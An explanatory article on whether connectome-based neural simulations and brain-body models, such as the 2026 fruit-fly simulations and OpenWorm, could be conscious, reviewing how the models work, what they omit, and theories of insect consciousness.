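# Evidence for consciousness in artificial neural simulations and embodied models

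## The systems in question and what a claim of consciousness says

A neural simulation is a computer program that calculates the activity of a network of model neurons. Some simulations copy the wiring of a real animal, such as the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* or the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, while others are not based on any animal. Researchers, and lately many hobbyists, also connect these programs to virtual or robotic bodies, so that the network controls the body and reacts to what happens to it. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether any such system could have experiences, partly because they disagree about which living animals have them.

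The question reached a wide public in September 2026. On 3 September the journal *Cell* published a complete wiring map of the central nervous system of an adult male fruit fly, called MaleCNS. The research campus HHMI Janelia, Google Research and groups in Cambridge had worked on it for a decade. The map contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, more neurons than any earlier brain map (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, so researchers can trace pathways from the eyes to the legs. HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) had announced the map eleven months earlier, but by September AI coding tools had become good enough for people to build simulations from a few prompts, as the Princeton researcher Arie Matsliah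 pointed out in Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026).

They did so within days. Evan Smith, a graduate student at the Georgia Institute of Technology, took two days, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, to make a simulated fly turn and tumble through a glass room in the game Minecraft, according to iFeng's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026). On 6 September the software engineer Alex Wormuth announced that he was training the fly network to play Doom, a shooting game from 1993. In his outline, quoted by Gizmodo (2026), each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, the program maps neural activity to the game's controls, and damage to the player triggers a stimulus to two dopamine cells. A day later Jessica Paquette posted a version for Super Mario 64 in which Mario jumps about and keeps bumping into walls. Leong's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (2026) also listed Beat Saber,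 a virtual-reality rhythm game. *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026), from the Hungarian site Qubit, described a developer who installed the network in a Strandbeest, a mechanical walking machine, and noted that the Doom fly still played poorly after several thousand rounds.

Some onlookers felt sorry for the fly. One commenter on Smith's video asked people to imagine being a simulated fly that cannot smell anything. A Reddit user accused the hobbyists of torturing a virtual fly, and somebody else, out of pity, built a "fly heaven" with flowering meadows and endless fruit trees. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, wrote that "virtual fly brains are not conscious." Qubit wrote that no conscious being suffers in any of the projects. The Arabic-language Al Bayan's *ذبابة أسيرة الإنترنت.. تلعب وتُعاقب ثم تذهب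 إلى العمل* denied that a conscious fly is locked in the machine, though it granted that the word "torture" is tempting. It compared the wiring map to a metro map that shows the lines and stations but nothing about the passengers. Wormuth doubted that his own fly was conscious. The blogger Matt Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, shared that doubt but still reported "moral queasiness". He was bothered by a lack of respect, and he asked what people would do when the map comes from a cat or a human baby.

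The question of consciousness came up before the fly, with OpenWorm, an open science project that set out to build a digital roundworm. In August 2016 a user of its mailing list, aldenc... (2016), in *Is the OpenWorm conscious?*, asked whether the simulated worm "has consciousness and is capable of making decisions on its own". Three days later another member, Vardaan Bhat, replied that an input-output mechanism controls the worm, as in any other computer program, and that it is "not a sentient being, but simply a program". The following May the first user asked whether the project could not make the worm sentient, or whether ethical concerns stood in the way.

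### What the words mean

A system is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, meaning that it has any experience at all. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A creature that saw colours and shapes but could not feel pleasure or pain would be conscious without being sentient. Anything sentient must be conscious, because pleasure and pain are themselves experiences. Mineault's denial of consciousness, if true, would therefore also settle the worry about torture, which concerns sentience.

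Many writers use "sentience" and "consciousness" differently. Webb takes sentience to be the capacity to feel and experience, and consciousness to be a "higher test of self-awareness". His sentience is therefore roughly phenomenal consciousness, so when he calls the fly connectome unlikely to be sentient, he doubts that it has any experience at all, not only that it suffers. In Harvard Political Review's *Minds that May Matter*, an article about OpenWorm, an official of the animal-rights group PETA likewise defines sentience as "subjective awareness of the world". The OpenWorm question of 2016 also brought in the ability to make decisions, which is different from feeling, since nobody thinks a chess program feels anything just because it selects moves.

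A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. It can be written as a square table, *A*, in which entry *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron *j* onto neuron *i*. Qubit lists 166,691 neurons and 124.2 million synapses for MaleCNS, an average of about 745 synapses per neuron. The full table would have some 27.8 billion entries, at least 99.5 per cent of them zero, because most pairs of neurons are not connected. HHMI Janelia's *Download the dataset* offers the whole connection graph as a 1.1-gigabyte file under a free licence. The file records structure but computes nothing, and hardly anyone supposes that such a file has experiences.

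A simulation is a program that computes how a modelled system changes over time, at any level of detail. To turn a connectome into a simulation, a programmer has to add a rule for how each neuron responds to its inputs. Most fly projects use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model neuron that sums its inputs, leaks charge, and emits a spike when its charge passes a threshold.

An emulation is a simulation meant to reproduce all the organisation that matters for the original's function, so calling a model an emulation is a claim about how good the copy is. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reported that in March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly brain, with about 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, driving a physics-simulated fly body, and that a cofounder presented it as the first embodiment of a "whole-brain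 emulation". Whether a model is an emulation depends on what its builders left out. Matsliah said of the September simulations that they "substitute the missing components with things that are not biological".

A brain-body model is a neural simulation connected in a loop to a virtual or robotic body, so that its outputs change its later inputs. In Wormuth's Doom set-up, the network's activity moves the player, which changes the view in the next frame, and that frame stimulates the sensory neurons. By contrast, when an experimenter switches on a simulated fly's sugar-sensing neurons and records which other neurons respond, the simulation has no body and no loop.

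### Four kinds of system

Claims of consciousness concern systems of very different sizes and origins, and an argument that supports the claim for one system may not support it for another.

*Toy networks* have a handful of units, often simple on-off switches, and aren't modeled on any animal. Theorists like being able to list every state such a network can be in. Three on-off units have 2³ = 8 possible states, whereas 302 of them, one for each neuron of the roundworm, would have about 8 × 10⁹⁰. Toy networks matter here because a theory of consciousness, applied literally, may imply that some of them are conscious, even though nobody builds them to be minds.

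*Worm-scale models* copy *C. elegans*, an animal about a millimetre long with 959 cells, 302 of them neurons. OpenWorm's stated aim was to model the whole body down to those cells. OpenWorm's Stephen Larson told Harvard Political Review that the closer the model came to the real biology, the more it could serve as a "virtual research animal". According to the article, virtual worms could spare live animals from experiments, but a laboratory that once kept dozens of animals can run thousands of simulations, so the number of sufferers would rise if simulated worms did suffer.

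*Fly-scale models* have roughly 550 times as many neurons. Their wiring comes mainly from two maps. FlyWire, a 2024 map of a female fly's brain, covers about 140,000 neurons, according to Live Science. The new MaleCNS map adds the nerve cord. Eon's fly uses FlyWire, while the Doom, Mario and Minecraft flies use MaleCNS, as do most of the other projects that alarmed people in September.

The remaining kind is the *robot run by an artificial spiking network*. An engineer designs or trains a network of spiking model neurons to steer a machine, without using any animal's wiring diagram. The body is real and the network can be any size. A walking machine run by a fly connectome does not belong in this group because its wiring comes from an animal, but the distinction can be unclear. Mineault found that some of the September projects trained a flexible control program on top of the connectome,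 or adjusted the connectome itself by training, and he judged the connectome "beside the point" in those cases. The behaviour in such a project may come more from the engineer's work than from the fly's wiring.

### Three claims in one sentence

People who think that a simulated fly might feel something tend to reason that the fly feels, that someone has copied its brain, and that the copy should therefore feel as well. Spelled out, "the simulated fly is conscious" usually joins three claims:

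1. The animal claim: the living fly is conscious.
2. The copying claim: the model keeps whatever it is about the fly that makes it conscious.
3. The computer claim: a computer running the model can host that feature, so that the program has experience and does more than describe it.

The computer claim follows from computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is sufficient for consciousness, whatever the hardware. Philosophers interviewed by Harvard Political Review disagreed about the claim. Stevan Harnad compared a simulated animal to a simulated waterfall, which is not wet. Daniel Dennett held that a sufficiently complex model would be "not importantly different from the real thing".

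People can deny that these systems are conscious for very different reasons, depending on which claim they reject. Bhat rejects the computer claim with the phrase "simply a program", an objection that would apply equally to a perfect copy of the worm. Qubit and Al Bayan dispute the copying claim. They argue that a wiring map leaves out the activity of a working brain, and that programmers fill the gaps with their own rules. Better data could in principle answer that objection. Webb has doubts about the animal itself, and places ants only just above rocks on his scale of sentience, but he is inclined to accept part of the copying claim because he believes the pattern of the neurons captures something essential of the fly.

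Since all three claims have to hold, confidence in the whole falls quickly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives the animal claim a probability of 0.5. Supposing it true, she gives the copying claim 0.1, and supposing both true, she gives the computer claim 0.4. The probability that all three hold is then

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.02,

or one in fifty. A person who is nearly certain that flies feel, and puts the animal claim at 0.95, gets only to 0.038 if the other two figures stay the same. On these numbers the quality of the copy matters far more than the inner life of the fly, although most of the public sympathy in September went straight to the fly.

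One in fifty is still not the probability that the simulation is conscious. A network could be conscious without copying any conscious animal, because its own organisation happens to be of the right sort. For toy networks and robots with artificial spiking networks this is the only route, as they have no original to take after. It is open to a bad copy of a fly as well, and even to a faithful copy of an animal that feels nothing. The full sum is therefore

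P(conscious) = P(all three claims hold) + P(conscious although at least one of them fails).

If our imaginary assessor puts the second term at 0.01, her total comes to 0.03.

The second term also affects what someone denying consciousness has to prove. Showing that a fly model lacks most of the fly's biology undermines the inference from the fly to the model, but it doesn't show that the model feels nothing. Bhat's objection is broader. If no program can have experience merely by running, then neither route can establish consciousness in something that exists only as a program, whatever it copies.

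Either route needs an account of what makes a system conscious, to determine what a copy must keep or a new network must have. Five families of theory supply most of the candidates. Integrated information theory (IIT) holds that consciousness is the irreducible causal power a physical system has over itself, measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, so that memory, planning and speech can all use it. Recurrent processing theory attributes consciousness to feedback from later stages of sensory processing to earlier ones. Higher-order theories hold that a perception is conscious only if the system also represents itself as having that perception. Biological views tie consciousness to life itself, for example to metabolism or the upkeep of a body that can die, or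 to particular properties of living nerve tissue.

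## What a brain-body model contains and what drives its behaviour

To apply a theory of consciousness to a model, researchers need to know what the model contains, and a video of its behaviour shows very little of that. When a simulated fly walks up to a slice of banana, the fly's wiring may be steering the walk, or an engineer's program may be. To find out which, researchers have to trace the signals from the wiring map to the legs and back.

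### Three maps of one species

Fly modellers mostly choose among three large maps. FlyWire stops at the neck, MaleCNS includes the nerve cord, and BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord) comes from a female. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, laboratories at Harvard Medical School and Princeton led the work on BANC, which appeared in *Nature* in June 2026.

The FlyWire map has about 360 synapses per neuron on average, MaleCNS 745 and BANC 207. Individual flies are unlikely to differ that much, so a good part of the spread probably comes from how each team imaged the tissue and detected the synapses. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) point out that Kenyon cells, the neurons in which a fly stores memories of smells, have about 37 outgoing links each in BANC and about 200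 in an earlier whole-brain map. These differences matter because programs built from such maps usually treat the number of synapses between two neurons as the strength of their connection.

### From a table of synapses to a running program

The usual recipe comes from Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They gave the same equations to each of 127,400 neurons from an earlier release of FlyWire. Write *v* for a neuron's voltage, *v*₀ for its resting voltage, and *g* for the input acting on it at the moment. Then

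τₘ · d*v*/d*t* = *g* − (*v* − *v*₀)

τₛ · d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

The first equation pulls the voltage towards *v*₀ + *g*, and lets it leak back to *v*₀ once the input has gone. The second makes the input die away. When *v* passes a threshold the neuron fires a spike, drops back to its resting voltage, and ignores everything for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike arrives at its targets after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds and changes the *g* of each by

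Δ*g* = ± (number of synapses) × 0.275 mV.

The resting voltage is −52 mV and the threshold is −45 mV, so a neuron's voltage has to rise 7 mV from rest for it to fire. The time constants τₘ and τₛ are 20 and 5 milliseconds. Shiu and colleagues took all of these values from earlier recordings and models of flies. They fitted only the 0.275 mV value themselves.

A single synapse has little effect in this model. When one spike reaches a resting neuron, the neuron's voltage rises for about 9 milliseconds and peaks at 0.16 of the initial jump in *g*. One synapse therefore raises its target's voltage by about 0.04 mV, and it takes about 160 acting together to produce a spike. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, ran the same model on twelve of Intel's brain-inspired chips and listed the connection weights. Most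 connections have fewer than 100 synapses, too few to make their target fire on their own, but the strongest excitatory connection has 1,897, many times the number needed.

Shiu and colleagues set the constant by driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second and choosing the value that brought MN9 to roughly 80 per cent of its maximum firing rate. MN9 is a motor neuron that helps to extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Mineault calls simulations this minimal "YOLO sims".

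The constant does not transfer well to another map. Minnick and colleagues kept it at 0.275 mV when they moved the recipe to BANC. In their network, MN9 stays silent when sugar input is 100 spikes a second and fires fewer than two spikes a second when it is 200. Shiu's team had used this response to set the constant, and in BANC it almost vanished. The two maps differ in more than their synapse counts, but the result is still a reason not to treat 0.275 mV as a measured property of flies.

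The plus or minus sign in the last formula depends on the transmitter that each neuron releases, which a classifier predicts from the microscope images. Neurons that release GABA or glutamate inhibit their targets, and all others excite them. When Shiu's team made glutamate excitatory instead, bitter taste no longer suppressed the feeding response, and the false positive rate in one experiment rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

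Shiu's model also treats dopamine neurons as excitatory, so they only push their targets closer to firing. In a living fly, dopamine changes the strength of other synapses, which lets the animal learn from reward and punishment. The "punishment" in the Doom project is a stimulus to two dopamine cells. In such a model, it would only add a little excitation unless the programmer added a learning rule.

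### How well the bare recipe predicts

Shiu's team tested the model on two reflexes, feeding and antennal grooming. They switched neurons on or off in the model, then did the same in live flies, using light to control neurons they had made light-sensitive. Earlier work had linked Ir94e neurons, a little-understood class of taste neurons, to attraction. The model predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding on weak sugar but would not stop it on strong sugar, and the flies behaved as predicted. Of the six neurons predicted to be necessary for the response to water, five were necessary in live flies.

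The grooming test used less prior knowledge. The team specified only which touch neurons sense the antennae and which neurons carry the grooming command out of the brain, and the model identified the known neurons in between. It also predicted that one group of touch neurons would fail to excite a grooming neuron. A person reading the wiring diagram would probably have guessed the opposite, because the group has 78 synapses directly onto that neuron, but recordings of the live neuron's activity confirmed the prediction.

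Of 164 such predictions, 91 per cent agreed with experiment. This figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because many of the tests come from a screen in which most neurons had no effect on feeding, and a model can score well there by predicting no effect. Without the screen, the figure is 84 per cent. When the team raised or lowered the constant by 30 per cent, accuracy over the full set fell to 88 or 85 per cent, so within a single map the results depend little on the constant's exact value.

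These are good results for a model with one fitted parameter, but they concern reflexes, in trials that last one simulated second. Shiu and colleagues do not trust the firing rates themselves and prefer to look for broad differences between conditions.

### What the wiring leaves out

Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, including Shiu and Mineault, explain in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) why wiring alone cannot determine how a circuit behaves. Two synapses that look alike in the images can act differently, and one may even be silent. A synapse's effect on its target also depends on ion channels, the pores in the membrane that set how easily a neuron fires, and on the shape of the branches that carry the signal. FlyWire records the anatomy in great detail, but not the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts and how easily a neuron fires. Without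 that information, Shiu's model treats every neuron as identical and every synapse as equally strong.

Some of the omissions cause visible failures in the models. A live fly jumps away from danger when a large neuron, the giant fiber, excites the motor neuron of the jump muscle. Much of that signal crosses gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells and do not appear in the wiring map. Minnick and colleagues found only 13 chemical synapses along this route. In their model, the giant fiber fires but the jump motor neuron does not respond until they manually add the equivalent of about a hundred synapses on each side.

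Vision fails for another reason, which *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) documents in a Strandbeest walking machine that runs MaleCNS with Shiu's parameters. The first stages of a fly's visual system signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes. When these cells are modelled as spiking units, they go quiet, and the builder found that neurons further along stayed at 0.9 spikes a second regardless of the camera image. The optic lobes, the fly's visual centres, hold more than half of the neurons in MaleCNS, so a large share of the advertised neurons do little in such a model. The builder instead calculated motion from the camera image with ordinary software and injected the result beyond the silent stages. The wiring from that point on works, and an approaching object makes the giant fiber fire at 132 spikes a second.

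According to *Fly Rig Anatomy*, other game projects, including a Doom program called DOOMFLY, feed the game's picture into cells in the eye or just behind it. They add a constant current or background noise to keep the cells active, but still report weak or no responses further along. If the picture never reaches the neurons that move the player, the loop through the screen is open in practice.

Model neurons also have no spontaneous activity, and inhibition cannot lower a firing rate that is already zero. A neuron called DNa02 steers a walking fly partly by shortening the strides of the legs on its own side. In the silent network, activating it turned the simulated fly the wrong way. The opposite problem occurs around the smell centres, where a loop of excitation switches on and never switches off. The Strandbeest builder found this in MaleCNS, where about 410 cells fire 400 times a second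 after any moderate stimulus. Minnick's team found it in BANC, where about two thirds of the Kenyon cells keep firing after the odour has gone. In a live fly, only 5 to 10 per cent of Kenyon cells respond to an odour. Because two separate projects found the same fault in different maps, it most likely comes from the recipe rather than an error in either map.

Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin, hormones, and neuropeptides change how a nervous system works from hour to hour. A hungry fly, a mated fly and a recently frightened fly respond differently to the same drop of sugar. Shiu's model has no such internal states, and its synapses never change, so it cannot learn. His team traces one of its wrong predictions to a neuron that probably releases neuropeptides. A conscious system may not need any of this, but a model that lacks hunger cannot suffer from it in the way a starving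 fly might.

### Eon's fly, link by link

The virtual fly that Eon Systems showed in March 2026 uses Shiu's model as its brain, and Shiu was on the team. Its body is NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints that runs in a physics simulator. In the video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust builds up, then walks on and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the fly works, and the team describes the project as an integration of existing parts.

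Brain and body exchange data every 15 milliseconds. The brain program computes its response to the latest sensory input, the body moves for 15 milliseconds of simulated time, and its new position determines the next input. Eon Systems concedes that this exchange may be too slow for some behaviours. In Minnick's model, the visual signal from an approaching object reaches the leg motor neurons within 18 milliseconds, so a signal can cross nearly the whole nervous system in roughly the time between exchanges.

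Sugar on the legs or proboscis activates taste neurons, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, at strengths the team chooses. Visual input first goes through a separate network, which Lappalainen and colleagues built from the wiring of 64 types of visual cell and then trained on a task. Eon copies that network's activity into the matching neurons of the main model. The company calls these signals "decorative" because they hardly affect what the fly does. A looming shape excites the escape neurons in the model without a body, but the team had not yet given the body an escape behaviour.

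More than a thousand descending neurons carry commands from a fly's brain to its nerve cord, but Eon reads out only a handful of cell types. DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, and oDN1 controls forward speed. aDN1 starts grooming, and MN9, a motor neuron in the head, starts feeding. The team chose by hand how to convert firing rates into movement, such as how sharply the body turns at a given rate, and describes these choices as "somewhat arbitrarily" made.

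Nothing below the neck in the model is based on the connectome, because FlyWire does not include the nerve cord. This gap is serious because the analysis of BANC found that local circuits near the moving body parts control much of a fly's behaviour. Eon fills it with controllers that engineers trained to imitate the movements of real flies. The company compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair in that the simulated brain sets a speed and a direction and triggers a few ready-made routines. The trained controllers produce the lifelike gait, which probably did most to persuade viewers that the simulation contained a fly.

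A publicity text reposted as Human Progress' *the first multi behavior brain upload* overstated how accurately Shiu's model predicted motor behaviour, giving 95 per cent when the paper reports 91 per cent, or 84 per cent without the easy cases. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported a plan to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years. It also noted that Eon had released code for the brain model, which was already public science, but not for the new part, the connection between brain and body.

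Eon's technical account, by contrast, says that the results do not yet prove that structure alone can recover a fly's full behaviour. It lists most of the omissions given above, adds that the brain-body interface is sparse, and calls the fly a research and demonstration platform. The omissions Eon lists mean that neither "emulation" nor "upload" is an accurate term for the fly. The account describes no trial with altered wiring, so it does not show how much the fly's particular connections contribute to its performance.

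### Scrambling the connections

To measure that contribution, a researcher can randomise which neuron connects to which while keeping the senses, the body and the interface unchanged. If the behaviour persists, the fly's particular wiring was not producing it. In 2019, *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* already compared the real wiring of a 20,089-neuron network with a shuffled version.

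Minnick and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers connected the wiring of a roundworm to the body of a simulated fly, through a decoder they had trained to imitate real flies. The body walked like a fly. Roundworms have no legs, so the knowledge of how to walk must have come from the decoder.

Their own model has no trained parts. It runs all 172,433 units in BANC's connection list with Shiu's parameters, including 6,404 that the map labels as glia, breathing tubes or other things that are not neurons. Before adding a body, the team wrote down criteria for success and then stimulated 15 pathways whose function biologists already know. They repeated each test on a scrambled copy of the network, in which every neuron kept its number of connections, their signs and their synapse counts but got random partners. Seven pathways met the criteria in the original network and,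 as they should, failed in the scrambled one. The results suggest that a pathway usually works if it supplies at least 2 per cent of its target's input, and fails if it supplies 0.02 per cent.

The team then put the network into the NeuroMechFly body and released 20 simulated flies in nine arenas, with 32 odour sources behind walls. Flies with intact wiring reached 95 per cent of the sources, and those with scrambled wiring reached 18 per cent. Flies without the mushroom body, the learning centre that contains the Kenyon cells, reached 11 per cent, not much above the 7 per cent of a random walk. The team also replayed a successful fly's leg commands from a slightly rotated starting position, with no sensory feedback. The replays reached 2 per cent of the sources, against 94 per cent for flies that could smell and see. The behaviour of this model therefore depends on both the wiring and sensory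 feedback.

However, the behaviour depends on the wiring only in a narrow way. A hand-written rule compares the odour on the left with the odour on the right and works out the turn. The network supplies one number to that rule, the "valence", which is the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance. When the team replaced the valence with a constant, the flies without a mushroom body reached all three sources in the test arena every time, and the scrambled flies reached 2.55 of the three on average. In the intact flies, the output of the mushroom body barely varies, staying between 153.7 and 154.9 spikes per step in every run. A fixed number therefore does about as well as the mushroom body, the fly's learning centre, for finding odours in these arenas. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that the connectome computes the turn.

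The network plays a larger part in behaviour when it can learn. The team added a rule that weakens the output synapses of active Kenyon cells whenever a punishment signal is on. Training lowered the valence from 1.41 to −0.33. All 20 flies had reached an odour source before training, but afterwards they turned away from it and none reached it. Punishment without any odour had almost the same effect, because the Kenyon cells in this network fire all the time. The flies learned to connect odour with punishment only after the team cut one class of synapses in the smell centres to 15 per cent of its strength. The punishment signal also came from outside the network, not from its own dopamine neurons.

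### Trained models and worms

Other groups fill the gaps by training. They keep the connectome's wiring, set the network a task, and let an optimisation program find the missing parameters. Lappalainen's visual network, built this way, predicts the responses of known visual neurons well. Such models have many more adjustable parameters, and Shiu's team mentions one with 734. Kording and colleagues warn that the parameters may suit only the task that produced them. Minnick's team adds that fitting the parameters makes it impossible to tell how much the wiring alone explains.

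Training can also produce convincing movement without a connectome. In a 2025 *Nature* paper from HHMI Janelia and Google DeepMind, Vaxenburg and colleagues described a simulated whole-body fly that walks and flies realistically. Its controllers learned by trial and error, follow simple steering commands, and contain no fly wiring. At least one other group has combined the two approaches by using the brain connectome as the architecture of a controller and training it to move the body. Good performance from such a model reflects both the wiring and the training, and separating their effects would require a comparison with scrambled wiring trained the same way.

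The roundworm is hard to model even though it has only 302 neurons and fewer than 7,000 synapses. Its neurons mostly do not spike, so the leaky integrate-and-fire model fits them poorly. Measurements in living worms also show that the wiring does not predict well how signals spread, partly because some signalling happens outside synapses. OpenWorm has responded by building its simulation in pieces, with one program for the nervous system, which can run at several levels of detail, and another for the soft body and the fluid around it.

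Zhao and colleagues went further with BAAIWorm, which they described in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024. Their model neurons have realistic shapes and several electrical compartments each, whereas the fly models treat each neuron as a single point. They built the network to match activity recorded in real worms and connected it in a closed loop to a body in a three-dimensional environment. The model worm zigzags towards an attractive target as live worms do, and the team altered the structure of its nervous system to see how activity and behaviour changed. BAAIWorm has much more biological detail per neuron than the fly models, but far fewer neurons.

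### Auditing a new model

Five questions are enough to assess most demonstrations. Mineault gives the example of the Beat Saber fly, whose creator admitted that it was overtrained on a single track and did not generalise to others. It also makes little use of what it sees. It therefore does badly on the questions about training and the loop, however impressive the video is. The table applies the questions to the three best-documented fly models and adds a warning sign to look for in each.

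| Question | Shiu and colleagues | Eon Systems | Minnick and colleagues | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the wiring come from? | FlyWire: female brain | FlyWire: female brain | BANC: female brain and nerve cord | The map lacks the circuits that would produce the behaviour |
| What did the builders fit or set by hand? | One constant, 0.275 mV | Strengths of sensory inputs and motor outputs | Rules linking network and body; one class of synapses in a variant | They tuned the model on the behaviour they now show |
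| What did they train? | Nothing | Body controllers, by imitation; the borrowed visual network, on a task | Nothing | The trained part could produce the behaviour with any wiring |
| Which loop is closed? | None; there is no body | Taste and touch, every 15 ms; vision has little effect | Smell and approaching objects, every 50 ms | Sensory signals die out before they reach the outputs |
| What happens when someone scrambles or damages the wiring? | Silencing single neurons weakens feeding, mostly as in live flies | No such test described | Sources reached fall from 95% to 18% (scrambled) or 11% (no mushroom body) | The behaviour survives, or nobody has checked |

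## Whether the modelled animal is itself conscious

If there were no case for consciousness in living flies, even a perfect copy of one would inherit none. Scientific opinion has recently become more favourable to the idea that flies are conscious. The Cambridge Declaration of 2012 attributed consciousness to mammals and birds and said that octopuses might have it too. The more recent New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness states that there is a realistic possibility of consciousness in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects, as Klein and Barron recount in *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025). That declaration relies heavily on lists of behaviours and does not explain how a brain as small as an insect's could produce experience.

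### From the midbrain to the insect brain

Andrew Barron, a neurobiologist, and Colin Klein, a philosopher, had proposed an answer in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016). Spelled out, their argument runs:

1. In vertebrates, connected structures in and around the midbrain, deep below the cortex, support the capacity for subjective experience.
2. They do this by simulating the moving animal in space. The simulation combines what the animal senses, what its body needs and how it is moving, all from the animal's own point of view.
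3. A simulation of this kind is sufficient for subjective experience.
4. Structures in the insect brain, above all the central complex, produce a simulation of the same kind.
5. Insects therefore have the capacity for subjective experience.

The evidence about vertebrates comes largely from injuries and anaesthesia. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, whose theory Barron and Klein adapted, was struck by how much cortex people can lose while staying conscious, and by how badly damage to the structures beneath it affects them.

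The central complex sits in the middle of the insect brain and tracks which way the animal is heading. When a fly turns, the whole scene sweeps across its eyes. Its brain uses a copy of the motor command to cancel that apparent motion, so it can tell its own movement from movement in the world. The heading signal lasts for a while after a landmark has gone, and insects can store the path they have travelled. According to Macquarie University's *What is it like to be a bee?*, the central complex combines memory, bodily needs and perception to choose an action, as the human midbrain does.

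Barron and Klein argue only about the capacity to have any experience. They accept that the human cortex shapes much of what people experience, so on their view insects might have only very simple experiences.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The most doubtful premise is that the simulation is sufficient for consciousness. Injuries can show that a person needs her midbrain to be conscious, but not that the midbrain is enough to make her conscious.

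### Objections and replies

The argument drew nineteen commentaries, and Klein and Barron (2016) answered them together in *Insect consciousness*. The neuroscientist Brian Key objected that no scientifically plausible theory makes the midbrain the site of experience. The philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson pointed to an anaesthesia study that Barron and Klein had themselves cited, which states that "minimal cortical activity is necessary" when people regain consciousness.

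In their reply, Klein and Barron quote the rest of the passage, in which consciousness returns before the cortex fully recovers. They add that hardly any cortex was active outside the anterior cingulate. Patients with damage to that region on both sides may stop moving and speaking, but there is substantial evidence that they remain conscious. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because some cortex was still active. Klein and Barron also warn that an animal that has lost its cortex differs from one that never had any. That is fair, but it also makes human injuries a poor guide to insects, which is a problem for their own argument because it starts from those injuries.

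Key proposed the stricter requirement that a conscious nervous system contain "observer" networks that represent its own sensory processing. Klein and Barron replied that an observer network comes close to putting a small spectator inside the brain, which explains nothing. If Key only meant circuits that summarise sensory data and feed the results back, they wrote, insects have those. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021) later developed Key's proposal into a hierarchy of forward models, which are circuits that predict the results of other processing. Both sides agree that the dispute is about what brains compute, and that insects do not need the same brain regions as people to be conscious.

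Others accepted that insects do clever things but denied that they feel anything. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2022), the philosopher Jonathan Birch describes the view that insects are "natural zombies", capable animals with no experience. Defenders of this view often argue that engineers could build a robot that does the same things, and that nobody would think the robot conscious. Klein and Barron give little weight to what people can imagine. They expect science to close the apparent gap between function and feeling, though nobody can yet say how.

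Klein and Barron also suspect that many critics are relying on Morgan's Canon, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's rule that researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one will do. They reply that the rule helps only if experience is a higher process, which they dispute. This answers the appeal to the rule, but it gives no positive reason to think that insects feel.

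### Phenomenal interface theory

In 2025 Klein and Barron set out more exactly what the brain has to compute. They start from the problem of choosing what to do next. A foraging bee needs nectar, pollen, energy for the flight home and safety from predators, and the worth of each changes with the state of the bee and of the hive. The theory holds that a part of the brain, the *phenomenal interface*, brings information about all of this into one framework. It then gives every available action a list of expected values, one for each need:

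π(senses, bodily state, stored values) = {(*a*₁, **Q**₁), (*a*₂, **Q**₂), …}

Here π stands for the interface, *a*₁ for an action, and **Q**₁ for its list of values. Another process then picks one action.

An example shows why the values need to stay separate for so long. Suppose a bee has three options, each scored for food and for safety:

- a rich flower with a spider on it: (10, 0)
- staying in the hive: (0, 10)
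- a poorer flower with no spider: (4, 4)

If the brain added the two scores, weighting food by *w* and safety by 1 − *w*, the poorer flower would always score 4 and the better of the other two would always score at least 5. Hunger and fear could change *w*, but no value of *w* would send the bee to the poorer flower, even though that flower is the sensible choice for an animal that needs both to eat and to survive.

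Klein and Barron identify the interface in insects as the central complex and the mushroom bodies working together. The central complex supplies a point of view, locating objects by their distance and direction from the insect. The mushroom bodies, together with neurons that release dopamine and related transmitters, represent how good or bad those objects are for the insect. Klein and Barron regard these two features as the core of having a subjective perspective.

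The theory gives no new reason to accept the 2016 argument that the midbrain's simulation is sufficient for consciousness. Klein and Barron assume that activity in certain structures is sufficient, then ask what those structures compute. They state this assumption openly and do not claim to explain why any computation should feel like something.

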